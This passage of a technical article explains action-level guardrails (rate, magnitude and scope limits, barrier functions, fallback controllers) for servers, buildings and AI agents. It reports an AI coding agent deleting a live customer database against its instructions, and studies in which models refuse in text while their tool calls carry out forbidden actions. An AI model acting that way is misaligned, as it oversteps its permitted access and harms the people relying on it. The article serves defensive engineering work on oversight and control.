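# Action-level guardrails for autonomous controllers: limiting the rate, magnitude and scope of actions, and falling back safely under uncertainty

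## What an action-level guardrail is and how a guarded control loop works

An action-level guardrail is a check that sits between an automatic controller and the system it runs. When the controller proposes a change, such as switching off a server, raising a drug dose or deleting a file, the guardrail allows, modifies or blocks it. It mainly limits how large a change may be, how quickly changes may follow one another and how much of the system they may affect. When information is poor, it makes the controller wait or hands control to a simpler method. Engineers build such checks into cloud services, aircraft, medical devices, trading systems and vehicles, and increasingly around AI agents.

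An outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, shows what can happen without an action-level guardrail. On February 28, 2017, staff were investigating a slow billing process in S3, the company's storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), a team member following an established playbook ran a command that should have removed a few servers. One input was wrong, and the tool removed a larger set, including servers that supported two other subsystems, one that tracks the location of every stored object and one that allocates space for new objects. Both subsystems needed a full restart, and S3 in the affected region did not return to normal for more than four hours.

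The command was well formed and came from an authorized person, so the tool ran it. AWS concluded that the tool had let the person remove too much capacity too quickly. It changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity.

A program can make the same kind of mistake as the person who typed that command. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a scheduled cleanup task at the network company Cloudflare, meant to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to withdraw. The task sent its query with an empty filter, received a list of all customers' address blocks, and began deleting them one after another. An engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, after about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks had gone offline.

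### The parts of the loop

The *controller* receives measurements, called *observations*, and proposes changes to the system, called *actions*. Each action has a type, a target and a size. The controller may be a fixed rule like Cloudflare's cleanup task, a neural network trained by trial and error, or a language model with access to tools. The guardrail does not depend on the controller's inner workings, so nobody has to trust them. An *invariant* is a condition that must hold at all times. The *gate* sits between the controller and the system and allows, changes or refuses each action.

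A small server fleet illustrates these terms. It has 100 servers in 5 zones of 20, where a zone is a group of machines that can fail together. Each server handles 50 requests per second, so the fleet can handle 5,000. Load is now 3,500 requests per second. It can rise by at most 5 requests per second each second, and it never exceeds 6,000, which is more than the current fleet can handle. Every 15 seconds, the controller decides whether to add or remove servers, aiming to save money. If it orders a new server at its next decision, that server will be handling requests within 180 seconds from now, including the wait for that decision. The invariant is that capacity never falls below load.

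### One cycle, step by step

Suppose the controller reads the load, calculates that 70 servers could handle it, and proposes removing the other 30. In a guarded loop, this proposal goes to the gate instead of directly to the servers.

The gate then checks the proposed action. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of safety checks for robots and vehicles, writes the gate as a function of four inputs: the proposed action, the estimated state of the system, the constraints in force, and the evidence on whether that estimate is reliable. Each constraint is a quantity that must not exceed zero. For the fleet, the obvious constraint is load minus remaining capacity, which after the removal is 3,500 − 70 × 50 = 0. The order passes but leaves no spare capacity, and one second later load may be 3,505. Checking only the current load is therefore too weak for this fleet. How many of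 the 30 servers can safely be removed depends on how far load can rise before replacements are serving.

Or's own example is a warehouse robot that proposes to drive toward a pallet at speed *v*. Its stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

where τ is the reaction delay, *a* the braking deceleration and *m* a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m. If something blocks the sensors' view so that they can confirm only 0.8 m of free space, the command must not go through as it stands. At 1.0 m/s the same formula gives 0.76 m, so a gate that can reduce the speed could let the robot carry on. The instruction to fetch a pallet is harmless, and the motor controller may well accept the speed if it relies on an outdated map. The error comes to light only when something checks whether the map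 is good enough to act on.

The gate has more options than yes and no:

| Response | Effect on the order to remove 30 servers |
|---|---|
| Allow | All 30 go. |
| Shrink | A smaller number goes, within the limit. |
| Refuse | None goes, and the controller may propose something else. |
| Delay | The order waits for newer measurements, or long enough for someone to cancel it. |
| Ask a person | An operator looks at the order and the evidence and decides. |
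| Fall back | The controller loses its authority for a time, and a baseline runs the fleet. |

The *baseline* is a simpler, usually less efficient way of running the system that people have vetted in advance, such as a rule that adds servers whenever load grows and never removes any. *Fallback* means switching to the baseline or to another prepared safe response.

Or's list contains all of these responses except delay, but a case from April 2026 shows why delay should be included. A coding agent was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, when it tried to fix a problem with its credentials by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the live customer database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company's dashboard held every such deletion for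 48 hours, during which the customer could undo it, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

Refusing an action can be unsafe. If load is climbing and the controller proposes to add servers, a gate that refuses may break the invariant, so adding and removing servers need different rules.

Last, the system carries out whatever the gate let through, and the gate records the observations, the proposal, the constraints, the evidence and its decision so that people can reconstruct what happened. The system should act soon after the check. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a program that checked only once, before it started, that its plan for DynamoDB's network addresses was newer than the plan in force. Unusual delays made that check out of date, and the program overwrote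 a newer plan with its old one. A cleanup process then deleted the old plan, along with every address for DynamoDB's regional endpoint.

### Three limits on the same action

A *magnitude limit* bounds the size of one action or the total size of several. A *rate limit* bounds how fast a setting may change or how often the controller may act. A *scope limit* restricts which targets an action may affect and how many at once.

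One of these limits is rarely enough, as removing servers from the fleet shows. A magnitude limit on single actions stops the order to remove 30 servers, but it doesn't stop a controller from removing two servers at every decision, which adds up to the same 30 servers after 15 orders in three and a half minutes. A rate limit prevents that rapid sequence by forcing a wait between removals, but if it counts only orders, it allows one huge order. If the controller's first removal of the day is two servers that belong to another team's database, only a scope limit stops it, because the order is within the other two limits. A scope limit alone would let the controller switch off its entire fleet at once, since every one of those servers is a permitted target. The S3 command was too large, too fast and aimed partly at the wrong subsystems.

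These limits can also reduce the damage from an error that nobody has diagnosed, because they don't depend on detecting it. Later in the DynamoDB outage, health checks on some AWS load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began alternating between passing and failing, even for healthy machines. An automatic rule then took capacity out of service, leaving some applications with too little to handle their load. AWS said afterward that it was adding a "velocity control mechanism" to cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such an event.

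### How this differs from training, text filters and monitoring

Training changes what the controller proposes, and it can make good proposals more likely even in situations that no rule-writer foresaw. A gate cannot improve the proposals, so a bad controller behind a gate does little harm but also little useful work. However, training does not set a bound on any particular action.

A language model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse one in chat but still act on it when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on the same harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools, such as one for wire transfers and one for changing a student's grade. Twenty fixed rules marked tool calls as unsafe based on each call's name and arguments. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe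 call when it had tools. The model with the lowest figure called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure reflects infrequent tool use rather than more careful choices. Explicit safety reminders in the system prompt cut the failure rate to 3% in one model but left it at 39% in another. The tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so wording may account for part of the gap between chat and tool use. None of the five is a frontier model.

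Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models and found the same split. Even when the prompt included safety reminders, they counted 219 cases in which a model refused in its text while its tool calls carried out the forbidden action. Enforcing rules at run time reduced information leaks in all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. A designer should therefore expect models to keep attempting them, and the gate has to block each attempt.

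An instruction in a prompt is weaker still. The agent in the PocketOS case had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them (TechRepublic, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*), but nothing outside the model enforced those instructions.

A text filter checks a model's inputs and outputs. It can stop harmful text, such as dangerous advice or a leaked medical record, where there may be no action for a gate to check. But "remove 30 servers" sounds harmless, and whether it is safe depends on the load. A text filter would also have had no prose to check in Cloudflare's cleanup task.

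Monitoring checks the results of actions, so it can reveal kinds of damage that nobody wrote a limit for, and its records show where the limits need to change. Its weakness is delay. Cloudflare's staff began working on the failures 17 minutes after the deletions started and needed another 33 to find and stop the task. Three quarters of the address blocks survived because the task worked through only about 22 a minute, in effect an unplanned rate limit. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). No operator reading alerts could have stopped it in time. Monitoring can also trigger a guardrail. Tuber and Trumic say that Cloudflare plans to detect changes that happen "too fast or too broadly" and halt them automatically.

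The gate enforces only the conditions someone thought to write down, and it also stops some harmless actions. The rules that Gupta and colleagues used fired on 1.4% to 3.4% of runs with benign requests, depending on the model. A gate built on those rules would have interrupted those runs, and each interruption would be a *false refusal* if the blocked call was harmless.

### Where the idea comes from

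The idea of a checkpoint that no program can avoid comes from computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor" that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Anderson's panel noted that one operating system of the time, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to meet the last condition. A gate must meet the same conditions, since it gives no protection if the controller can go around it. However, a reference monitor checks only who may do what, not how much or how often. Railway's interface, for example, checked permissions before it deleted the PocketOS volume, but the request passed because the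 agent had found an access token that covered the customer's whole account.

Limits on the size and speed of actions are older than computers. Industrial engineers have long used limiters, which hold a signal such as engine speed or valve position within a fixed range, and interlocks, which make one action impossible until some condition holds. For example, an interlock can prevent a press from closing while its safety door is open.

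Aerospace engineers added the prepared fallback so that they could fly new control software before they could prove it safe. They paired the new software with a simple, proven controller that could take over, which became known as the Simplex architecture. Learned controllers pose the same difficulty. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap", in which operators will not trust such software until it has been tested extensively, and will not test it extensively until they trust it. Mathematical proofs about neural networks do not yet close this gap because they work only for small problems and short time spans. The framework therefore adds two protections in flight, a monitor that checks the network for signs of declining performance and a separate guardrail that enforces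 hard constraints.

Language-model agents have brought the same problem into ordinary business software, with a much wider range of possible actions. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that "prompts are not enforceable constraints" and that a model's output should count only as a proposal, which a separate set of rules accepts or rejects. In their view, a system needs more formal structure as it gains autonomy. Their article is conceptual and does not test the claim. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed the evidence for agents that help run networks and cloud services. They found it comparatively strong for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, and much less complete for agents that change configurations or run a closed loop on their own.

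## Turning a safety requirement into a limit on actions

A gate cannot check a safety requirement like "keep the service running", but it can check whether an order would leave fewer than 88 servers running. To turn the requirement into a limit that a gate can check, an engineer lists the types of action the controller can take, works out how each could cause harm, writes an invariant that rules out the harm, and calculates how large an action can be before it puts the invariant at risk. This calculation needs a model of how the system responds, and the strength of the limit depends mostly on how good that model is.

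### How each action can do harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard-analysis method that engineers use in aviation and other high-risk industries. It centers on the *unsafe control action*, which leads to a hazard in a particular context under worst-case environmental conditions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four ways this can happen: the controller gives a harmful command, withholds a needed one, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops one too soon or continues it too long.

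The Handbook's main example is an automatic brake on an airliner. Braking is essential after landing but dangerous during takeoff, so the safety of the command depends on the context. Braking can also be unsafe if it starts too late after touchdown or stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. If a command includes a number, the analyst also checks whether that number could be too small, too large or in the wrong direction. For example, it is hazardous to brake too weakly on landing, or so unevenly that the aircraft turns. The analyst must define the context by the aircraft's true state, not the controller's estimate of it, because a wrong estimate is one cause of unsafe commands. The analyst also keeps an unsafe command on the list even if another safeguard should catch it, since that safeguard may fail.

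The same questions about the server fleet give this table:

| Way of doing harm | Removing servers | Adding servers |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Too few servers remain for the load that may arrive before replacements start. | Mostly a waste of money. |
| Withheld | Mostly a waste of money. | Load outgrows capacity. |
| Mistimed | The order goes through just as load begins to climb. | The new servers start after load has passed capacity. |
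| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | A rule that removes two servers at every decision keeps running after the surplus has gone. | Ordering stops while load is still rising. |

Reversing each harmful entry gives a constraint on the controller, such as "do not remove servers if too few would remain for the load that may arrive." This constraint still lacks a number, as do several of the Handbook's brake constraints, one of which requires braking "within TBD seconds after touchdown". Engineers can use STPA to identify what kind of limit to write, but they have to derive the number from how fast the system can change and how fast it can recover.

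A gate can refuse a harmful action, but it can't make a controller take an action it has omitted. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, using the example of a calendar agent that moves clashing meetings and emails the people affected. In their scenario, the agent moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and reveals the appointment to colleagues. They consider what each person could lose and derive two rules that software can check. An email must leave out anything its recipient has no right to see, and the agent must email each attendee once after every change to an event. A gate can enforce the first rule by refusing emails that break it. The second rule requires an action, so they put it on a "mustlist", alongside lists of what to block, what to allow and what the user must confirm. They then checked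 every sequence of steps up to a set length in a formal model of the agent and found no violations when the rules were in force. This result applies only to the model, and they had not yet built an engine to enforce the rules on working agents.

STPA can also produce rate limits. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies it to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. One hazard it identifies is that the agent works faster than people can notice a problem and step in. The matching constraint requires the system to slow the agent down, or hold back its output, until oversight catches up. The analysis used public documents without operational data, and the paper notes that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards. A completed STPA table is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing.

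### Why the actions need types

This procedure works only if the analyst can list the types of action the controller can take. For example, "remove *n* servers from zone *z*" has one number and one target, so an analyst can ask the four questions about it and a gate can compare *n* with a limit. The analysis for a dozen such types takes a few pages.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, build a gate for language-model agents. The model chooses an action from a fixed list and fills in its parameters, each of which has a declared type. A checker that contains no language model then allows or denies the action based on its parameters and context, such as who the user is. Separate trusted code turns each allowed action into a tool call. The model never writes that call, so no text it produces, however persuasive, can change the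 checker's rules. The gate deliberately guarantees only that every action that runs is on the list and allowed by the checker, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

A shell command, the free-form text that programmers and coding agents use to operate a computer, has no such list. A delete command, an overwrite, a move or a script that the agent has just downloaded can each make a file disappear. Which files a command deletes may depend on a variable whose value does not appear in the text. Often the command contains no number that a gate could compare with a limit.

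A gate that only checks whether such commands are well formed can still block valid ones. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10% of the valid ones. All of these false alarms came from its check of the options given to each tool, which relied on incomplete help texts. Checking whether a valid command is also safe is harder. *CARE* (2026) describes a gate that settles the clear cases with fixed rules and sends the rest to a language model. This keeps most checks fast and predictable, but the doubtful commands, where a fixed rule would be most useful, depend on the model's judgment.

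Longer plans are harder to verify. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), plans of 5 to 30 actions in bounded settings, such as customer service, are within reach of current verification methods, but plans of 50 to 500 or more actions in open-ended settings, such as software engineering, are not.

A controller limited to a typed list of actions can do only what somebody foresaw. Doshi and colleagues accept this and argue for agents that each do one narrow job, because nobody can state precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. The limit makes a coding agent much less useful, since much of its value lies in commands that nobody planned for. A reasonable compromise is to define typed actions for the few operations that can do serious damage, such as deleting a storage volume or changing production capacity, and to run free-form commands only where they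 cannot reach the systems those operations affect.

### Leaving a way back

An action can get the wrong limit even when it is typed and its invariant is exact. This happens with the order to remove 30 servers if the gate checks only the current load. The order leaves the fleet safe for the moment, but failure may then be unavoidable.

The limit should therefore require that an action be *viable*, meaning that the fallback can still keep the invariant afterward. For the fleet, suppose the controller removes some servers now and the baseline takes over at the next decision. The servers it orders will be running within 180 seconds from now. Load can grow by 5 × 180 = 900 requests per second in that time, and until then the remaining servers have to carry all of it. If *n* servers remain, then

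$$50n \ge 3{,}500 + 5 \times 180 = 4{,}400, \qquad \text{so } n \ge 88.$$

The controller may remove at most 12 of the 100 servers. The calculation sets how many servers must remain, so splitting the order into smaller ones does not get around the limit. If load stays the same, the guardrail will accept six orders to remove two servers each and reject the seventh.

The same arithmetic shows when the controller can't safely withhold an order for more servers. At every decision, the servers running plus those on order must cover the current load plus 900, or 6,000 if that is less. With 100 servers running and none on order, more must be ordered as soon as load passes 4,100. If the order waits for the next decision, 15 seconds later, the new servers may start only after load has passed 5,000. Refusing actions can't place an order, so the baseline has to place it. The check on removals is stricter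 and counts only running servers, because a server on order can't yet answer requests.

The limit is sensitive to its assumptions. If recovery took 240 seconds instead of 180, the fleet would need 94 servers, and the controller could remove only 6. If load could rise by 10 requests per second each second, the fleet would need 106 servers, more than it has now. The calculation also assumes the load reading is current, so an old reading requires a larger margin.

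Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a guardrail works better when it predicts the effects of commands several steps ahead. They gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that were safe for driving but could ruin its mission, for example by skipping a checkpoint or using up the fuel budget. Without a guardrail, the car completed its mission in about 44% of 108 runs. A monitor that checked the mission rules only against the current state detected faults in 41% of runs, but the success rate stayed at 44%, in part because the monitor often stepped in after the mission had become impossible to complete. Another monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected any command that would leave the car unable to complete its mission, which raised the success rate to 73%. A Simplex-style safety system that checked only for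 driving hazards detected none of these faults, because its rules didn't cover checkpoints or fuel. Tsai and Hariri used a simple highway simulator and designed the faults themselves, so the 73% is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work on real roads. The failure of the current-state monitor is more likely to carry over, because any system that recovers slowly has the same problem.

### Barrier functions

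Control engineers have a general way of writing such limits. They define a function *h* that turns the state of the system into one number, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. They then require every action to satisfy

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step *k*, $x_{k+1}$ is the state that follows the action, and γ is a constant that the engineer chooses. The number *h* is a safety margin, and γ is the largest share of that margin that one step may use up. If every safe state has at least one available action that meets the condition, *h* is a *discrete-time control barrier function*. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, use it in this form.

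Induction shows that the condition keeps the system safe if it starts in a safe state, where $h(x_0) \ge 0$. If $h(x_k) \ge 0$ at some step, then $(1-\gamma)h(x_k) \ge 0$, because $1-\gamma$ is never negative. The condition makes $h(x_{k+1})$ at least that large, so $h(x_{k+1}) \ge 0$ as well. Applying this from the start gives $h(x_k) \ge (1-\gamma)^k h(x_0) \ge 0$ for every $k$, so the margin may shrink toward zero but never becomes negative.

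For the fleet, hold load steady at 3,500 and let *n* be the number of running servers. The viability calculation requires 88 of them, so take $h(n) = n - 88$, which is 12 at the start. Removing *r* servers leaves $n - r$, and the condition becomes

$$n - r - 88 \ge (1-\gamma)(n-88), \qquad \text{which simplifies to } r \le \gamma\,(n-88).$$

With γ = 1, the controller may remove all 12 servers at once. With γ = ¼, it may remove 3, then 2, then 1 at each of the next four decisions. The permitted number then falls below one, and the fleet stays at 91 servers. A smaller γ therefore limits both the rate and the total number of removals, so some possible savings are missed.

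The induction protects only what *h* measures, so a badly chosen *h* gives a valid proof of the wrong property. An engineer who copied the invariant directly would write $h(n) = n - 70$, and with γ = 1 the condition would allow the order for 30 servers. Rising load is a separate problem because it can use up one and a half servers' worth of margin between decisions, even if the controller removes nothing. When the margin is close to zero, no available action meets the condition, because a server ordered now will not be running by the next decision. So $n - 88$ works as a barrier function only while load is steady. One repair is to include servers on order in the state, so that an order raises *h* as soon as the baseline places it, while removals still count only running servers.

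*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that barrier functions are generally hard to derive by hand. The model that predicts $x_{k+1}$ will also have some error. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the engineer knows a bound on that error, a stricter condition can account for it and preserve the guarantee. Without such a bound, the induction proves the guarantee only for the model, not for the real system.

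### Choosing the nearest permitted action

When a proposal fails the check, the gate can often find a substitute instead of refusing. A common method is to choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } a \text{ being permitted.}$$

Here $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action and $a^{*}$ is the action the gate lets through. If the proposal is already permitted, it goes through unchanged. For the fleet, with γ = 1, an order to remove 30 servers becomes an order to remove 12.

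With several settings and an unknown system, both the set of permitted actions and the closest one are harder to find. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, solved both problems with a simple learned model. Suppose *c* is a measured quantity, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit *C*. A small neural network looks at the current state and estimates a list of numbers *g*, which gives how much *c* will change for each unit of each setting. The prediction for the next step is then $c + g \cdot a$, and the nearest permitted action has an exact formula:

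$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c + g\cdot a_{\text{prop}} - C}{g\cdot g}\right), \qquad a^{*} = a_{\text{prop}} - \lambda g.$$

The numerator is how far the proposed action would overshoot the limit. Suppose a room is at 24 °C with a limit of 26 °C, and each unit of the first setting warms it by 2 degrees and each unit of the second by 1. The proposal (1.5, 1) would take the room to 28 °C, 2 degrees over the limit. The formula gives λ = 2/5 = 0.4, which lowers the first setting by 0.8 and the second by only 0.4 because the first has more effect on the temperature. The substitute action is therefore (0.7, 0.6), which brings the room to exactly 26 °C.

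Dalal and colleagues placed this "safety layer" after a controller learning by trial and error in four simulated tasks, such as steering a spaceship between walls. They repeated each task with ten random seeds and counted no violations in any run, even early in training. The usual alternative, penalizing the controller for going near the walls, left many violations at every setting they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the controller with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they could learn.

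Those zeros are results from four tasks, not a proof. The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time. The tasks also suited the method because the controller could correct course in one or a few steps. Dalal and colleagues set each limit slightly inside the real boundary to leave room for those steps. A system as slow to recover as the server fleet would need the viability calculation first.

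Making the smallest correction at each moment does not always minimize the total correction. A drone flying toward an obstacle may get no correction at first and then need a violent one. Autenrieb and colleagues added a learned estimate of future corrections to a barrier filter for a simulated drone, so that it could turn slightly earlier. This cut total correction by about half, averaged over 100 starting conditions. The filter still enforced the barrier condition throughout, so a bad estimate could cause unnecessary corrections but could not make the filter allow an action that the condition forbids.

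Replacing a disallowed action with a similar permitted one isn't always useful. Half of a database migration may be worse than all of it or none, and a smaller payment may be the wrong amount. In these cases, the gate should refuse the action.

### Guaranteed and predicted limits in two real buildings

A trial in two commercial facilities shows which of these limits an engineer can guarantee in practice. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this work by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. A learned controller ran the plant that chills water for air conditioning, first on a university campus and then in a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and which machines to run.

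The team gave it 59 constraints on the settings themselves and 24 on later sensor readings. To choose an action, the program generated 100,000 candidates that all met the 59 constraints, so it could not select one that broke them. For each candidate, a group of neural networks then predicted the sensor readings that would follow. The program dropped the candidate unless

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

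where μ is the average prediction, σ measures how much the networks disagree, α sets how cautious to be and *u* is the limit. The more the networks disagreed, the more margin a candidate needed. From the remaining candidates, the program usually picked the one with the best predicted energy use.

The controller's design therefore guaranteed the 59 constraints on settings, but the 24 constraints on readings held only when the predictions were good enough. In the trial for which Luo and colleagues report figures, the learned controller met the constraints on readings most of the time, about as often as Trane's rule-based controller. Some of these constraints were so tight that both controllers violated them. The building-management system also ran its own safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

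The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and found energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. So a controller can obey dozens of hard limits and still use less energy than a tuned rule-based one. But the trials didn't include a controller without those limits, so they can't show how much harm the limits prevented.

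Writing the constraints was a large part of the work. Facility managers could look at a situation and tell whether it was acceptable, but they had never needed to express their rules mathematically. Some sets of constraints conflicted so that no action satisfied all of them, and engineers had to go back to the managers to learn which ones were necessary. A gate also needs a planned response for when no action satisfies every constraint, usually a switch to the baseline.

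The prediction model had a less obvious fault. The old rule-based controller had left many settings almost constant, so a network trained on its records could predict sensor readings accurately while ignoring the settings, which would make it useless for comparing actions. Dalal and colleagues met a version of the same problem, in which training data with less varied actions gave a more accurate model but a worse safety layer. Anyone judging a learned limit should therefore check whether the model responds correctly when the action changes, which accuracy on past records doesn't show.

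### When nobody can model the effects

All of these limits depend on predicting what an action will do. Arithmetic is enough for servers, and a neural network trained on recent data worked tolerably well for chilled water. But nobody has an equation for what follows when an agent emails a supplier, edits a shared document or merges a change into a large codebase, so an engineer cannot calculate a recovery time or write a useful *h* for these actions. The same is true of a large share of what language-model agents do. Cruder limits on the number, size and reach of such actions still work, because they need little or no prediction.

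Another response is to learn the viability check from experience. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a guardrail called ReGuard that reads a text description of the situation and judges the agent's next action by its likely consequences. The designer supplies only a *failure margin* ℓ, a number that is negative once something has gone wrong, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. The value of a situation *z* is then

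$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),$$

where π is a way of choosing actions and $s_t$ is the state at time *t*. In words, *V* is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the guardrail does everything it can to avoid failure. If *V* is negative, no choice of actions prevents failure, so the situations where it is zero or more are those from which a way back exists.

ReGuard is a small language model, with about a billion parameters, that learns by trial and error in a simulator to estimate this quantity for each possible action. If the estimate for the agent's proposed action is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes its own recovery action. It does not need access to the agent's internals, and the same copy protected three agents without retraining.

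When ReGuard chose the actions in a simulated driving task, 77.3% of runs reached the goal safely and 18.8% failed. A reference guardrail given the true positions instead of a text description succeeded in 85.2% of runs and failed in 13.2%. General-purpose models that were only prompted to do the same job did much worse. The best of them, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5% of runs. Those models are now well behind the frontier, so the gap may have narrowed. In a shopping task where the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout, ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, but eight carts are too few to tell which is better.

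Pandya and colleagues also tested a guardrail that had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a failure. They paired it with a separately trained recovery policy that, when it drove the whole way, did nearly as well as the reference guardrail. This combination still brought little improvement, because the monitor triggered too late for any recovery to work. Learned guardrails therefore need to account for viability, just as calculated ones do.

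ReGuard loses the guarantee. It recognized nearly all the actions it could recover from, but only 56% of those it could not. It let the other 44% through because it overestimated its ability to recover, which is the worse way for a guardrail to err. It also needs a simulator that reports realistic failures during training, and for emails or code changes such a simulator may be as hard to build as the missing model. It learns one definition of failure at a time, so a new requirement would probably mean more training.

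A designer can still use a learned guardrail without weakening the proven limits by applying the typed actions and calculated limits first. The learned guardrail then screens only the actions they allow, so its mistakes cannot widen them. Its recovery actions need to pass the same hard checks as the agent's proposals, because otherwise the guardrail becomes a second, unchecked controller.

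## Limiting how large an action may be

The viability calculation showed that at least 88 servers must keep running at the current load. A gate can enforce this limit as a minimum fleet size, a cap on each order or a budget for a series of orders. Any of these can stop the order to remove 30 servers, but they behave differently when the controller repeats an order, when load changes and when the system needs a large correction.

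### Choosing the form

An *absolute range* limits the value that an action can lead to. For the fleet, it could run from 88 servers to 120, the number that can handle the highest possible load. The controller can't leave this range, however many orders it sends. But the designer has to know where the safe region ends, and for the fleet that depends on the load. At a load of 4,000, for example, the floor is 98 servers. The gate must therefore recompute the floor from the latest load reading, and a wrong reading produces a wrong floor. A fixed floor is safe at every load only if it is set at 120, which rules out any savings.

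A *maximum step* limits the size of each change, for example to ten servers per order. The designer can set it without knowing where the safe region ends, and it gives some protection when the range is wrong. Suppose the load reading is stuck at 1,000 while the true load is 3,500. Without a step limit, the gate would compute a floor of 38 and allow one order to remove 62 of the 100 servers. With the limit, the first order leaves 90 running, which is still safe, but repeated orders can still remove too many.

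The cap on a single change can be a fixed number or a percentage of the current value. A 10% cap suits both a fleet of 100 servers and a fleet of 10,000, while a cap of ten servers would allow almost no change in the larger fleet. Percentage caps work poorly for small fleets, however. Ten percent of nine servers is less than one, so rounding down prevents any change, and rounding up lets the controller eventually switch off the last server. Equal percentage changes in opposite directions also don't cancel, since removing 10% of 100 servers leaves 90 and adding 10% to that gives only 99. A designer can set both a fixed cap and a percentage cap, applying the smaller to removals and the larger to additions, so that a small fleet can always grow.

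Mistaken additions to the fleet mostly waste money, so the gate can cap removals tightly and let additions go up to the ceiling of 120. A single limit for both is simpler, and it is better when mistakes in either direction do comparable harm or nobody knows which is worse.

### How small steps add up

Suppose the gate has only the 10% cap and rounds down to whole servers. The controller requests the largest permitted removal at every decision, and load stays at 3,500.

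| Time | Removal allowed by the cap | Servers left | Capacity (requests/s) | Servers left if the gate also has a floor of 88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 | 90 | 4,500 | 90 |
| 15 s | 9 | 81 | 4,050 | 88 |
| 30 s | 8 | 73 | 3,650 | 88 |
| 45 s | 7 | 66 | 3,300 | 88 |

The fourth removal breaks the invariant, 45 seconds after the first. If load had been rising at its fastest, it would have reached 3,650 at the third removal and exceeded capacity a second later. The mistake is the second removal, which the cap allows even though it leaves 81 servers, fewer than the 88 from which the baseline is guaranteed to recover.

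A smaller cap only delays breaking the invariant. If each order may remove a share *p* of the remaining servers, then *k* orders leave about $N(1-p)^k$ of the original *N*, and that number keeps falling for any *p* above zero. With a 5% cap, the ninth removal breaks the invariant, two minutes after the first.

The remedy is to limit where the orders lead. Let *n* be the number of running servers, *r* the proposed removal and *F* the floor. The gate then requires

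$$r \le \min(0.1\,n,\ n - F).$$

With *F* = 88, this allows ten removals, then two, then none, as the last column of the table shows.

A *cumulative budget* reaches the same result by adding up the removals. If the fleet starts with $n_0$ servers and the removals so far are $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_k$, the gate requires

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k \le B.$$

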